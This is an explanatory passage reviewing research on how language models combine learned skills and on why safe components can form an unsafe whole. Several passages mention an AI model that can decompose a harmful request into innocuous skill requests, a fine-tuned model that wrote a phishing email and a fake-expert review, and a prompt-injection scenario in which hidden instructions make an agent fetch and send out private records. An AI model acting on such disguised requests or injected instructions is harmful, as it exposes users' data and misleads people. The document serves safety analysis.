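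They conclude that the models learned a general skill of combining, which they call a meta-skill. One of their sample answers suggests a more modest conclusion. The request was for a text about plumbers that contained an accusation of hypocrisy, a syllogism, a proverb and some self-motivation. The fine-tuned LLaMA accused someone of smoking while telling others to stop, quoted the proverb about pride and a fall, and promised a video game as a reward. All three came from the examples in its prompt. Its syllogism concluded that no mechanic is a plumber. This follows from its premise that no plumber is a mechanic, so its other premise, that all plumbers fix pipes, was unnecessary. The original model had managed only the accusation, so fine-tuning did help, but in this case it seems to have taught the model to include more of the skills in one text rather than to make them work together.

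The researchers also note that many safety tests ask directly for something harmful, but a user could instead ask for a text that shows several skills and never mention the purpose. The fine-tuned LLaMA wrote a product review by a fake expert and an email meant to lure readers into clicking a link, which the original model could not do. These examples show how a request can disguise a harmful purpose, but they are poor evidence that harmless skills add up to a harmful result, because they are only two anecdotes and the parts were not all harmless. The prompt for the email illustrated "email writing" with a scam message, and the review required a false claim of expertise.

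### Skills learned from the prompt

A model may also have to combine skills that it has only just learned from the prompt. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with prompts that contained examples of two simple operations, a few examples of the two combined, and a new combined problem to solve. Arbitrary symbols marked the operations. For instance, a star before two words meant "replace each with its opposite", and a hash sign after them meant "swap them", so with both symbols "rich humble" should become "proud poor". The models had to learn from the prompt what the symbols meant, but not what opposites were. The study used nine combined tasks and 12 open models. The oldest models were from the first Llama family, and the newest included Llama 3.3 and two models distilled from DeepSeek.

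More examples of the combined task helped the models, but more examples of the separate operations usually made them worse at it. Llama-13B's score fell by 7.5 percentage points on average when the number of examples of each operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed only one of the operations, and were more likely to perform a given operation alone when the prompt contained more examples of it. They also identified relevant examples mainly by their symbols, and less by what the examples showed.

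Writing out the intermediate step did not reliably fix this. Given "grow respect" with both symbols, one model correctly wrote "shrink disrespect" as the first step. It should then have only swapped the words, but it also took their opposites again, which gave "respect grow", so it performed each operation correctly but applied the wrong skill in the second step.

Liu and colleagues then numbered the steps and rewrote each example of a single operation as part of a longer procedure, with question marks in place of the missing steps, so that the model could tell where the operation belonged. This gave the best average accuracy for 10 of the 12 models. One Mistral model scored 71 percent with ordinary examples and 88 percent with the rewritten ones.

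So these models had the individual skills but needed help planning how to combine them, which a user or a program can often provide. Such failures may also be becoming less common, since Llama 3.3 reached 92 percent just by writing out the intermediate steps, up from 77 percent without them. The study did not include the strongest models of its time, such as GPT-5.

### Programs that divide up the work

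Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, move part of the combining out of the network and into the harness, the scaffolding around the model. In the usual harness, the model rereads the whole history of the task before each action, and this history soon becomes longer and less familiar than anything in its training. The harness they favour, a Recursive Language Model, stores the long input outside the model. The main model writes code that splits the input into pieces, sends each piece to a new language model call and processes the answers. Each call therefore receives a short problem of a familiar kind, even if the whole task is new.

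The researchers trained a Qwen model with 30 billion weights by reinforcement learning on short tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. One task required labelling many short pieces of text and answering questions about the whole collection. With the Recursive Language Model harness, performance on the long versions closely followed performance on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often did better in training but improved less on the long versions. Some of what the model learned carried over to other subjects. For example, practice at finding documents with a similar writing style helped it find similar mathematics problems.

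These are fairly strong examples of recombination, because the code uses the output of one call to decide what happens next. But the plan that solved the training tasks could also solve the test tasks. On eight harder benchmarks that needed different plans, the same training raised the average score from 15.3 to 22.3. The model scored 22.6 without a harness. A stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, gained only 2.4 points.

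The smaller model gained 12.4 points when the researchers trained it on artificial practice tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had studied sample problems from each benchmark, worked out a plan for solving them, and built these practice tasks with different content that the same plan would solve. The improvement therefore depended on a more capable model finding the right way to divide up the work. After learning the plan, the smaller model could apply it to new material.

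### Paragraphs and chains

The language tests give partial credit to a model that gets most of the skills right. On requests that combined five skills, GPT-4 earned full marks only 36 percent of the time, but it earned 86 percent of the points for individual skills. A paragraph that is missing one of the five skills is still usable, whereas in a chain, where each step needs the previous step's output, an error at step two spoils everything after it. The skills in a paragraph also don't depend on each other in this way, since a metaphor can work even if the syllogism next to it is invalid. A high Skill-Mix score is therefore weak evidence that a model can carry a result through five operations.

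The distinction between blending skills and chaining them matters because harmful capabilities can take either form. A manipulative message is mostly a blend, so the evidence from Skill-Mix and from Zhao and colleagues is fairly directly relevant to it. Breaking into a computer network is more like a chain, because an attacker has to gain access, then find the data, then steal it.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to this second form. They took 87 tasks that their trained model solved 97.5 percent of the time and joined them at random into chains of four. The model had to solve each task to receive the next, with two attempts at each. If joining the tasks had not made them harder, it should have finished at least 90 percent of the chains, but it finished 55.2 percent. Advising the model to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered this to 47.2 percent, but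 training it on examples of doing so raised it to 77.5 percent. The original Qwen3.8-27B could solve the individual tasks only 57.7 percent of the time, and the same training lowered its success on chains from 19.3 to 9.9 percent.

Even this is an easy kind of chain, because each answer only unlocked the next task, which didn't otherwise depend on it, and the software showed whether the answer was right. An attacker's tools might give such feedback when a login fails, but many real procedures give none until the end. Still, the model performed much worse when it had to join tasks it could already do, and training that taught it no new task recovered over half of the loss. Developers have good reason to provide such training, since ordinary office work and programming also involve chains of tasks.

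## Whether training on single skills is enough

If a model can combine skills as soon as it has learned them, every new skill extends what it can do with all its old ones, whether or not its developer wanted that. If it also has to practise combining them, premise 2 holds only for models that have had that practice. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning results didn't settle this question, but reinforcement learning allows a cleaner test. Researchers can reward one copy of a model for solving single-skill problems and another for solving combined ones, then test both on the same new combinations.

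### Single functions and pairs

Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 functions that each change a string of characters in a fixed way. One deletes any character that repeats the one before it, so "aab" becomes "ab". Another puts angle quotation marks around every character. The functions had meaningless names, such as func_16, so that a model could not guess what they did.

In the first stage, the researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, all 25 functions one at a time. They showed it a function's definition, had it work out the result for various strings, and kept the correct solutions. They then fine-tuned it on these solutions with the definition removed, so it had to remember what a function such as func_16 did.

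The second stage was RL that rewarded only a correct final string. One copy of the model was trained on single functions, another on pairs such as func_15(func_16(x)), and a third on both. The researchers used only some of the functions in this stage and kept the others for testing. The model had already learned every function in the test but had never been trained to combine any of them.

The copy of the model trained on single functions reached about 90 percent accuracy on problems with one function, but stayed below 25 percent on problems with two and near zero on those with three or more. The copy trained on pairs reached 64 percent on problems with two functions. Its accuracy also rose from 5 to about 30 percent on problems with three functions and from 1 to 15 percent on those with four, although it had not been trained on either kind.

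Training on the pairs helped much less without RL. When the researchers repeatedly fine-tuned another copy of the model on correct solutions to the same pairs, it solved only 15 percent of new pairs and never more than 2.6 percent of three-function problems.

Yuan and colleagues also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort the answers to three-function problems by type of mistake. The copy trained on single functions ignored the combination in more than half of its answers, for example by working out only one of the functions, and misread how the functions were nested in over a third. The copy trained on pairs never ignored the combination, and its most common mistake was getting an individual function wrong.

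On problems with five functions, the copy trained with RL on both single functions and pairs led the model from the first stage by 4 percentage points with one attempt at each problem and by about 25 with 1,024. This wider lead counts against some researchers' argument that RL only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. They point out that the original model often catches up if it gets enough attempts, as it did here on problems with one or two functions. The earlier model may still have had a tiny chance of solving the remaining five-function problems, but it was too small for a user to rely on.

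The ability to combine also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player has to reach a target by doing arithmetic on a few given numbers. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 38, as 5 × 7 + 3. The researchers taught a model the basics of Countdown along with the string functions, then used RL on strings only. The model solved about 17 percent of three-number problems before RL, 20 percent after RL on single functions, and 35 percent after RL that included pairs. With four numbers, it solved about 6 percent after RL that included pairs, while the others stayed near zero. A model with the same string training but no Countdown training failed completely.

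This result is notable because nobody had rewarded the model for solving a Countdown problem. But even the smallest Countdown problem combines two numbers, so the model was extending a kind of combination it had encountered before.

### What combining costs

The earlier calculation for long tasks, which assumed independent errors and no errors from joining the steps, can also be used to judge these scores. A model that gets each function right 90 percent of the time should solve 0.9² = 81 percent of two-function problems and 0.9³ = 73 percent of three-function problems. After practice on single functions, the model solved under 25 percent of the two-function problems and almost none of the three-function problems. The shortfall, at least 56 points for two functions and about 73 for three, is an estimate of the accuracy lost in combining functions.

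Practice on pairs greatly reduced the accuracy lost in combining functions, but the loss was still large for longer combinations, which the model had not practised. If the pair-trained copy was about as reliable on single functions, combining lowered its accuracy by 17 points for two functions, about 43 for three, and about 51 for four, where accuracy would have been 66 percent if combining had added no errors.

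The 81 percent benchmark is rough. The second function receives whatever the first one produces, which may be an unusual string. For example, the function that adds quotation marks triples the length of its input, so a model that is 90 percent reliable on ordinary strings may do worse on the result. Some of the shortfall would then come from harder steps rather than from trouble combining them. But if certain strings are difficult for every function, the errors fall on the same problems, and a model with no trouble combining functions would score above 81 percent. A later function can also hide an earlier mistake, as when a model wrongly doubles a letter and the next function deletes repeats.

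He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, prove a version of this calculation that doesn't assume independent errors:

chance of failing the whole task ≤ C · ε

Here ε is the error rate on single-step tasks, and C measures how well those tasks cover the situations that arise within the whole task. For a task with T steps, C is at least T if the model has some chance of reaching every step without a mistake. C equals T only when the single-step tasks contain the same mix of situations as the steps of the whole task.

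With ε at 10 percent and two steps, perfect coverage would guarantee at least 80 percent success, close to the earlier figure of 81 percent. Yuan and colleagues' model failed more than 75 percent of the time, so C would have to be above 7.5. Either the model's practice hardly covered the strings it met in the middle of a problem, or the model handled a function differently inside a larger expression, which the proof assumes does not happen. The answers that ignored the combination suggest the second explanation.

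The first stage may partly explain that. Llama's earlier training data presumably included plenty of nested function calls in ordinary code, but the first stage then trained it on questions with exactly one function. Llama may have learned to treat every such question as involving one function. If so, some of the measured difficulty comes from narrow training, and a model with more varied training would have less difficulty from the start.

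### From parts to wholes, and back

He and colleagues also tested whether the gap between parts and wholes depends on how the steps fit together. They describe a task as a graph, in which each node is one use of a skill and an arrow connects two nodes when the second needs the result of the first. This gives three levels of difficulty:

- a chain that repeats one skill
- a chain that switches between skills
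- a graph in which the work divides into branches, whose results the model later has to merge

The researchers built the chains from operations on lists, search trees and other structures in which programs store data. A single-step problem might ask for one insertion. A chain might start with the list [1, 2, 3] and ask the model to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, and insert 5 at position 1. Positions are counted from 0, so the answer is [2, 5, 4, 3]. The branching task was to build a segment tree, in which each entry above the bottom row summarises the entries below it.

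The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion weights, on single steps and another on whole tasks, for the same number of training steps. The practice problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the tests went up to 30. Practice on single steps slightly improved performance on repeated insertion. It brought little or no gain when the chain mixed insertions and deletions, and the model did no better than the original as the number of switches between the two increased. On the branching task, every version of the model was nearly perfect at single steps, but the score of the version trained only on single steps soon fell to almost zero on whole trees.

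The copy that practised whole tasks did much better on them and usually matched the other copy on single steps. Two other models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, showed the same pattern on mixed chains. Even with this practice, accuracy on the branching task still fell sharply as the problems got longer.

It makes sense that practice on whole tasks carries over so well to their parts. If a mistake in the first step always ruins the final answer, a model can't get that step wrong more often than it gets the whole task wrong, so a model that is good at the whole task must be good at its first step. Being good at the individual steps doesn't similarly guarantee being good at the whole task. The copy trained on whole tasks also got more practice, because a problem with ten operations provides ten times as much practice with the operations as a problem with one. This can explain why it kept up on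 single steps, but not why the copy trained on single steps couldn't build a tree despite being nearly perfect on the parts.

A small experiment with software tools gave a similar result. Training on requests that needed one function call did not carry over well to requests that needed several, while training on requests that needed several helped with both. But these calls don't have to depend on each other, so the model may only have learned to make more than one call.

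*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu et al., 2025) tested harder combinations, from mathematics. It used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two kinds of problem separately, with about 1,000 problems in each experiment, then tested the model on problems that needed both skills. The model improved a lot on some of the separate skills. For example, its accuracy on problems about rotating polygons rose by nearly 70 points from 13 percent. On the combined problems, it improved little or not at all in most cases, typically by about 6 points at best.

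Two pairs of skills did better, gaining 7.5 and 15 points. When the researchers replaced either skill in these pairs with a related one, the gain shrank considerably, and replacing both often eliminated the gain or turned it into a loss. They conclude that RL on separate skills can help with a combination if the skills are closely related and the model has practised both enough.

Some of the failures probably have simpler causes. After training, the model still solved only 22 percent of the pattern-matching problems, so even free combination would have given a low score wherever that skill was necessary. In other cases, knowing both skills may not be enough. One of the paper's examples trains a model to find the greatest common divisor of two integers and the real roots of a polynomial, then asks for the greatest common divisor of

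x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4

The answer, x² + 1, has no real roots, so comparing the real roots of the two polynomials will not find it. The model has to adapt one of its methods, for example by applying the procedure for integers to polynomials. Sun and colleagues chose problems that cannot be solved by applying the two skills one after the other, so their results are evidence about a more demanding kind of combination than a chain of string functions.

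### When there is nothing to reward

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found that rewarding a model for combining skills can also fail. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on an arithmetic with eleven numbers, in which counting past 10 returns to 0, and replaced the numbers with symbols so that the model could not rely on ordinary arithmetic. The model had to either carry out a series of additions and multiplications or work backward from the result to find the starting number.

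Each combined problem linked several parts, with the answer to one part appearing in the next. The researchers fine-tuned one version of the model on ordinary problems only, and another on ordinary problems plus some combinations of two very short parts. They then used reinforcement learning to train both versions on combinations of three to five parts. The version that had seen two-part combinations improved substantially, but the other did not improve at all, although it had learned both kinds of part.

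Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. The results probably differ because RL can only reward a solution that appears among the model's attempts. In both studies, training compared each attempt with a group of others at the same problem, so the model learned nothing from a problem when every attempt in the group failed.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues used groups of eight attempts. At least one attempt in a group will succeed 57 percent of the time if the model's success rate is 10 percent, but less than 1 percent of the time if the rate is 0.1 percent. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model could occasionally solve. A model that has never linked two parts may almost never succeed if it starts with problems of three to five parts.

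Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, put this condition in mathematical form. Suppose a share p of the model's attempts joins the steps in a particular way. Let Δ be the difference in success rate between these attempts and the others, and let r be the overall success rate. Among successful attempts, the share that joins the steps in this way is higher than p by

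p(1 − p)Δ / r

Suppose a model joins the steps correctly in 1 percent of attempts, half of these succeed, and no other attempt does. Then 0.5 percent of all attempts are rewarded, and every rewarded attempt joins the steps correctly. Correct joining is therefore 99 percentage points more common among rewarded attempts than among all attempts, so training will favour it. If the model never joins the steps correctly, there is no such increase.

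The model trained without two-part examples had already been trained on problems with two to five arithmetic steps. It could carry a result from one step to the next within a problem, but it had not learned to carry an answer from one problem to another. A model can therefore be good at one kind of combination and still need examples of another.

In the same study, RL was very effective at teaching the model to choose between methods it already had. Some versions had learned only to work forwards from the start of a problem, others only to work backwards from the result, and others both. After RL on problems with six to nine steps, the versions with one method solved 58 and 51 percent, while those with both solved 96 percent because they had learned which method suited each problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no case in which RL produced a method absent from the fine-tuning examples.

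### Operations and the connections between them

To solve a combined problem, a model has to know what each function does and where each result goes. Kong and colleagues call the functions "skills" and the connections between them "routing". For example, the last step of a three-step problem might use only the first step's result, or the first two results joined together. Kong and colleagues took 24 of Yuan and colleagues' string functions and added ten such connections.

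The researchers first fine-tuned a model on worked solutions to three-step problems, then continued with RL on either single steps or three-step problems. Accuracy on new four-step problems was 4.8 percent before RL, 14.8 percent after RL on single steps, and 42.6 percent after the same amount of RL on three-step problems. Single-step RL helped a model that had already seen combinations, but three-step RL improved accuracy almost four times as much. Three-step RL also taught the model to apply single functions, even though neither stage of its training had presented them alone.

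In another experiment, the researchers removed eight of the functions from the RL problems, which made the model worse at new combinations containing them. Adding these functions back one at a time improved accuracy little on the longer combinations, but adding back combinations that contained them restored much of the lost accuracy. The results were similar for connections. When the researchers removed one kind of connection, adding shorter problems that used it helped more than adding longer ones.

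The fine-tuning examples mattered too. After RL on problems that used every function, the model solved 55 percent of new three-step combinations if the fine-tuning examples had covered all the functions, but only 36 percent if they had left out four. Both versions scored at least 96 percent on familiar combinations, so testing only on those would have shown almost none of the difference.

Kong and colleagues offer a theory for why a model doesn't have to see every combination of skills in training. If it has learned the skills and the connections between them as separate parts, it can handle a new arrangement as long as training included a compatible example of each place where two parts meet. For example, such a model could chain f, g and h after seeing f's result go into g and g's result go into h, even if it had never seen all three together. The theory doesn't guarantee success if two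 of the parts have never met in a compatible way. The experiments fit the theory, but they measured only the model's answers, so they don't show that the network stores the parts separately.

### Models that lack a part

Practice at combining skills is of little use to a model that lacks the individual skills, as the Countdown result suggested. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested this with invented biographies. They taught Qwen-2.5-1.5B to answer some questions from facts it had memorised and others from facts in the prompt. Combined questions required both. One might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's new chief editor. The prompt would name the editor, and the model would have to recall who the editor's business partner was and what that partner did.

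On tests with familiar patterns, models trained on one kind of question solved 94 percent of the memory questions and 99 percent of the prompt questions. Multiplying those rates gives a rough estimate for a model with both skills, which should solve about 93 percent of combined questions if combining the skills adds no difficulty. A model fine-tuned on both skills separately solved only 35 percent, which suggests that combining them adds a lot of difficulty. This estimate is even rougher than the one for the string functions. On questions with a type of relationship missing from the training questions, the same calculation gives under 3 percent, but the model scored 24 percent.

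The researchers then trained the models with RL on 12,800 combined questions. The model that had learned both skills nearly doubled its score, including on unfamiliar types of relationship. Models that had learned only one of the skills improved much less. Models that had first trained on a small number of combined questions also improved much less, even though they had scored about as well as the two-skill model before RL. This shows that a model's initial score on combined questions can be a poor guide to what it will learn.

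Once the model had the individual skills, it needed relatively little training data to learn to combine them. It improved significantly after training on 50 combined questions. With 12,800, about 7 percent of the full set, its average score matched that of a model fine-tuned on all 181,000. Before RL, 86 percent of its errors involved a fact in the prompt, usually early in the chain. Afterwards, 70 percent of the remaining errors involved a memorised fact, usually near the end. The model had mostly learned to connect facts from the prompt with memorised ones, and was now limited by its memory.

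These "atomic" skills were themselves composite, since the separate questions already required chains of two to five facts. The model could already follow a chain within its memory or within the prompt, and only had to learn to follow chains that used both. This may explain why so few examples were enough.

### Why the results differ

Differences in what the models were trained to do explain most of the disagreement. The middle columns of the table cover only the training within each experiment, not what the original model had already learned.

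| Experiment | Combined examples before RL | Combined problems in RL | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, single functions | None | None | Under 25% for two functions |
| Yuan and colleagues, pairs | None | Two functions | 64% for two, about 30% for three |
| Sun and colleagues | None | None | Small gains or none in most cases |
| He and colleagues, single steps | None | None | Little or no gain on mixed chains |
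| He and colleagues, whole tasks | None | 5 to 10 operations | Clear gains, even on longer chains |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, no examples | None | Three to five parts | No gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, with examples | Two parts | Three to five parts | Large gains |
| Kong and colleagues, single steps | Three steps | None | 14.8% for four steps |
| Kong and colleagues, combinations | Three steps | Three steps | 42.6% for four steps |
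| Cheng and colleagues, both skills | None that crossed sources | Questions that crossed sources | Score nearly doubled |

Models that practised only single skills during RL combined them poorly every time. OMEGA's training corresponds to Yuan and colleagues' single-function condition, which also failed, so its result doesn't contradict their optimistic conclusion. Both results suggest that models need to practise combining skills.

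Every model that practised combinations improved, except the one that started with three to five parts and no simpler examples. The model trained by He and colleagues also began with fairly long chains, but it could probably solve some of them from the start, because inserting and deleting items is a common programming exercise. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' disguised arithmetic gave their model no such advantage. The best explanation is therefore that RL can extend a way of combining skills that the model produces at least occasionally, but has trouble creating one that it never produces. Researchers could test this by starting the same model on two-part problems and gradually increasing the length, without showing it any worked examples.

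The studies also seem to disagree about what should come before RL. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on separate skills prepared a model better, and that a model fine-tuned on combined questions gained almost nothing from RL. Kong and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning on combinations. But they also found that RL helped least when the fine-tuning examples already included every combination in the RL problems, and most when they included none of them. This overlap may explain the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues divided one collection of combined questions between fine-tuning and RL, so unless they separated it by pattern, the model saw much the same patterns in both stages and had little left to learn from RL. The two studies also used different tasks and defined a single skill differently, so overlap may not be the whole explanation.

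### Larger models with broader training

The models in these experiments had few chances to learn to combine skills, other than some of their pre-training and the problems the researchers gave them. A large general-purpose model has many more. Its training text includes programs in which one function uses another's result, proofs that build on earlier lines, and instructions with many dependent steps. Developers then use RL on programming and mathematics, where the reward usually depends on solving the whole problem. Such a model resembles the ones in the table that saw combinations and then practised more of them, so its developers may already have done much of the training needed to combine skills. GPT-4's results on Skill-Mix, which it achieved without training for that test, are consistent with this.

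Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, provide some evidence from ordinary mathematics. They linked pairs of existing problems by making a number in the second depend on the answer to the first. For instance, if X is the answer to the first problem, the second might contain a number Y and state that Y is 6 less than X. They tested two models with 1.5 billion weights that had already trained heavily on mathematics. Accuracy was lower on the pairs than on single problems, by 19.7 points for OpenMath-Reasoning-1.5B and 15.4 points for JustRL-1.5B.

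Much of this drop would occur even if combining problems added no difficulty, because the model must get both right. OpenMath-Reasoning solved 81.5 percent of the single problems in all eight of its attempts, so its average accuracy was at least that high. With no added difficulty, its score would fall by at most 0.815 − 0.815², or about 15 points. JustRL solved 88.5 percent in all eight attempts, so its score would fall by at most about 10 points. The actual drops exceed these limits by about 5 points, and part of that could come from the altered wording. The added difficulty could lower scores by somewhat more than this, since the limits are the largest drops possible without it. But its effect is probably far smaller than the 56 points or more that Llama lost on pairs of string functions.

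JustRL is OpenMath-Reasoning after further RL on ordinary math problems. This training raised its accuracy by 2.3 points on single problems and by 6.6 points on linked pairs. More reliable answers to single problems would account for about 4 of those 6.6 points. The rest may come from the model getting better at combining skills, although the training included no linked pairs. Ordinary math problems usually take several steps, so they may give some practice in combining skills.

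Xu and colleagues trained models with 4, 8, 14 and 30 billion weights on linked pairs of problems. Compared with RL on the same number of single problems, this raised average scores on existing mathematics and science tests by 2.2, 2.4, 3.4 and 11.5 points respectively. The 11.5-point gain may reflect a poor comparison run, because the 30-billion model did worse than the 14-billion one after RL on single problems. Still, the gains give developers another reason to train on combinations.

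Most of the other experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion weights, and all of them are much smaller than the strongest current systems. Larger models are likely to need less practice, but we can't tell from these experiments how much less. The experiments also don't show that a model that combines skills well in one field will do so in every field. Practice on whole tasks improved He and colleagues' model only modestly when a new task also needed skills it had not practised. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model could link steps but not problems. A large model will probably do best when the combination is common, such as looking something up and using the result in a calculation, and worst when a task joins two fields that people seldom bring together.

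This means premise 2 depends on a model's whole training history, not only on what it learned about a dangerous subject. A developer could remove every example of a harmful combination, and the model could still produce it if it has the component skills and has learned to make similar connections elsewhere. Countdown is a small example of this, though the model's success rate fell from 35 percent with three numbers to 6 percent with four. Someone who can retrain the model may also be able to supply the missing practice with few examples. Cheng and colleagues needed only 50 for a clear improvement, but in a task where a program could write the questions and answers. A long real task, such as breaking into a computer network, would require far more connections, and good examples would be harder to get.

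## Why safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole

A model that combines skills reliably is dangerous only if some combination of its skills is dangerous. According to Premise 3, a combination can be dangerous even when every part is harmless. Spera uses a small mathematical model to show that a whole can be unsafe even when every part would pass a perfect safety check.

### Capabilities and rules

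The model consists of a finite set of capabilities and a set of rules. Each rule has the form "all of S together give T", where S and T are sets of capabilities. For example, S might contain the ability to read private files and the ability to send data, and T the ability to leak a file. Mathematicians call this structure a directed hypergraph. Its arrows can start from several points at once, whereas each arrow in an ordinary directed graph runs from one point to another and so can only show that one capability gives another.

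A system starts with a set of capabilities, A. If A meets a rule's conditions, applying the rule may add new capabilities, which may meet the conditions of further rules. The set reached when no rule adds anything new is the closure of A, written cl(A). Spera marks some capabilities as forbidden and calls A safe if cl(A) contains none of them.

Three capabilities are enough to show the problem. Call them u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and let the only rule be that u₁ and u₂ together give f. Then:

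- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, because the rule also requires u₂
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, because the rule also requires u₁
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

So {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe, but their union isn't. This proves that safety is non-compositional, meaning that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. The checks on the parts missed this even though they covered everything that each part could reach alone.

The failure requires a rule with at least two conditions. If every rule had only one, we could trace any capability reached from A and B together back to a single starting capability, which must belong to A or to B. A or B alone could then have reached f.

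The more conditions a rule has, the more ways two safe sets can combine into an unsafe one. *Safety as Computation* (2026), a follow-up to Spera's paper, gives a minimum of 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 pairs of safe sets with an unsafe union for a rule with k conditions and a forbidden result. This is the number of ways to divide the conditions between two sets so that each gets at least one, which is one way for two conditions and 15 for five. The count assumes that neither set has another route to the forbidden result.

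*Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves a similar theorem for agent skills, in a model where the order of capabilities matters. A skill with capabilities a and b allows four arrangements: a, b, a then b, and b then a. Reviewing two such skills separately therefore covers eight arrangements. An agent that can use all four capabilities, each at most once, has 64. If both skills are safe alone, any unsafe arrangement must be among the 56 that the separate reviews didn't examine. Most of those would be harmless or make no sense, so their number doesn't measure the danger.

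### A harmless example

Useful capabilities arise in the same way. Spera's main example is a program that books a trip to Paris. A shortened version has six capabilities and three rules:

- Understanding the request gives flight search and visa checking.
- The traveller's profile and flight search together give price comparison.
- Price comparison and visa checking together give flight booking.

Suppose the program starts by understanding the request and having the traveller's profile.

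| Round | New capabilities | Capabilities so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Understanding the request, traveller's profile | 2 |
| 1 | Flight search, visa checking | 4 |
| 2 | Price comparison | 5 |
| 3 | Flight booking | 6 |
| 4 | None | 6 |

The program gains nothing if it starts with only the profile, and it stops after round 1 if it starts with only the request. Flight booking therefore depends on both starting capabilities, just as f depends on u₁ and u₂. If the owner had forbidden the program to spend money, reaching it would be a safety failure, even though the rules would be the same. In Spera's full 12-capability version, the program starts with the same two and reaches the other ten in five rounds. The last is a discounted package that requires a flight, a hotel and insurance.

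An algorithm can compute a closure quickly by giving each rule a counter that starts at the rule's number of conditions. Whenever the system gains a capability, the algorithm subtracts one from the counter of every rule that requires it. When a counter reaches zero, the algorithm adds that rule's results to the set of capabilities. The work grows in proportion to n + mk, where n is the number of capabilities, m the number of rules and k the largest number of conditions in any rule. For 1,000 capabilities and 10,000 rules with up to three conditions each, this is about 31,000 basic steps, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

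Anyone who has the rules can therefore check a whole system in one run, however many parts it has, and repeat the check whenever someone adds a skill. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, which shows only that checking each part separately is not enough.

### The smallest unsafe combinations

Removing capabilities from a safe set always leaves it safe, because the smaller set cannot reach anything the original could not. A second paper by Spera, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), translates the model into Datalog, a rule-based language for querying databases. The translation shows that the underlying mathematics is decades old and that its application to AI safety is new.

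A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one member is removed, as {u₁, u₂} does. A system is unsafe exactly when its capabilities include at least one such set. If every minimal unsafe set had only one member, checking each part separately would be enough, because every unsafe system would contain an unsafe part. More precisely, then, premise 3 requires at least one minimal unsafe set whose members come from different parts.

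If those members come from three parts, checking every pair isn't enough either. *Unsafe Only in Combination* gives the example of an agent that can read untrusted messages, access a private database and send data out. An attacker can hide instructions in a message that make the agent fetch private records and send them out, but only if the agent has all three abilities.

Spera also mistakenly claims that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems with no known fast algorithm. We can decide this by computing the closure of the set, then the closure of each smaller set that leaves out one member. For a set of ten capabilities, that takes 11 fast calculations.

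Listing every minimal unsafe set can take a very long time, though, because there may be so many. Suppose a forbidden result requires 20 ingredients, and two different tools can supply each ingredient, for a total of 40 tools. There are over a million ways to choose one tool per ingredient, and each choice is a minimal unsafe set. Spera suggests preparing the list in advance and checking new groups of agents against it. But one closure calculation on a group's combined capabilities can show whether the group is unsafe without the list. The list would mainly help people decide which tools to keep apart.

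The three-capability example contradicts another of Spera's claims, that a new capability adds less to a large collection than to a small one. Adding u₂ to an empty set adds one capability, but adding it to {u₁} adds two, u₂ and f. A reviewer who believed in diminishing returns might examine the hundredth skill less carefully than the tenth, even though the hundredth has more skills to combine with.

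The first paper is a preprint, and Spera, of the company Minerva CQ, has filed a provisional patent on the method. Anyone can check the three-capability proof by hand, but the claims about the method's practical value need independent tests.

### An old problem in computer security

Security researchers have studied this kind of failure since the 1980s. *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (McCullough, 1987) introduced the idea of a security property that still holds when systems are connected. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examined whether noninterference has this property. Noninterference requires that the actions of users with secret access do not affect what the public can observe. Two systems can each satisfy a version of this requirement and still leak information when connected.

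For example, suppose a machine receives secret messages and also sends secret messages of its own at random. When it stops, it publishes whether the total number sent and received is odd or even. The public learns nothing about the messages the machine received, because its random messages could have produced either result. Now connect two such machines that stop at the same moment, so that each one's random messages go to the other. Both machines count every message that passes between them, so their results match unless other secret messages arrive from outside. If one publishes "odd" and the other "even", the public knows that an odd number of messages came from outside.

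This leak requires messages to travel in both directions. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that connecting systems without such feedback preserves noninterference. It also gave a way to preserve noninterference when there is feedback. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) described another property, restrictiveness, which any system built by connecting restrictive systems also has.

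Checking each part separately can therefore work if the property being checked still holds when the parts are combined. For agent skills, "has no network access" is such a property, provided that no combination of skills creates network access, but "cannot leak a file" is not. Properties that still hold are often stricter, so they also rule out harmless actions. A ban on network access, for example, also stops the calendar from updating.

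The problem also affects software that people use. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* shows that two programs can each satisfy the version of noninterference that several practical security tools enforce, yet become insecure when they run side by side.

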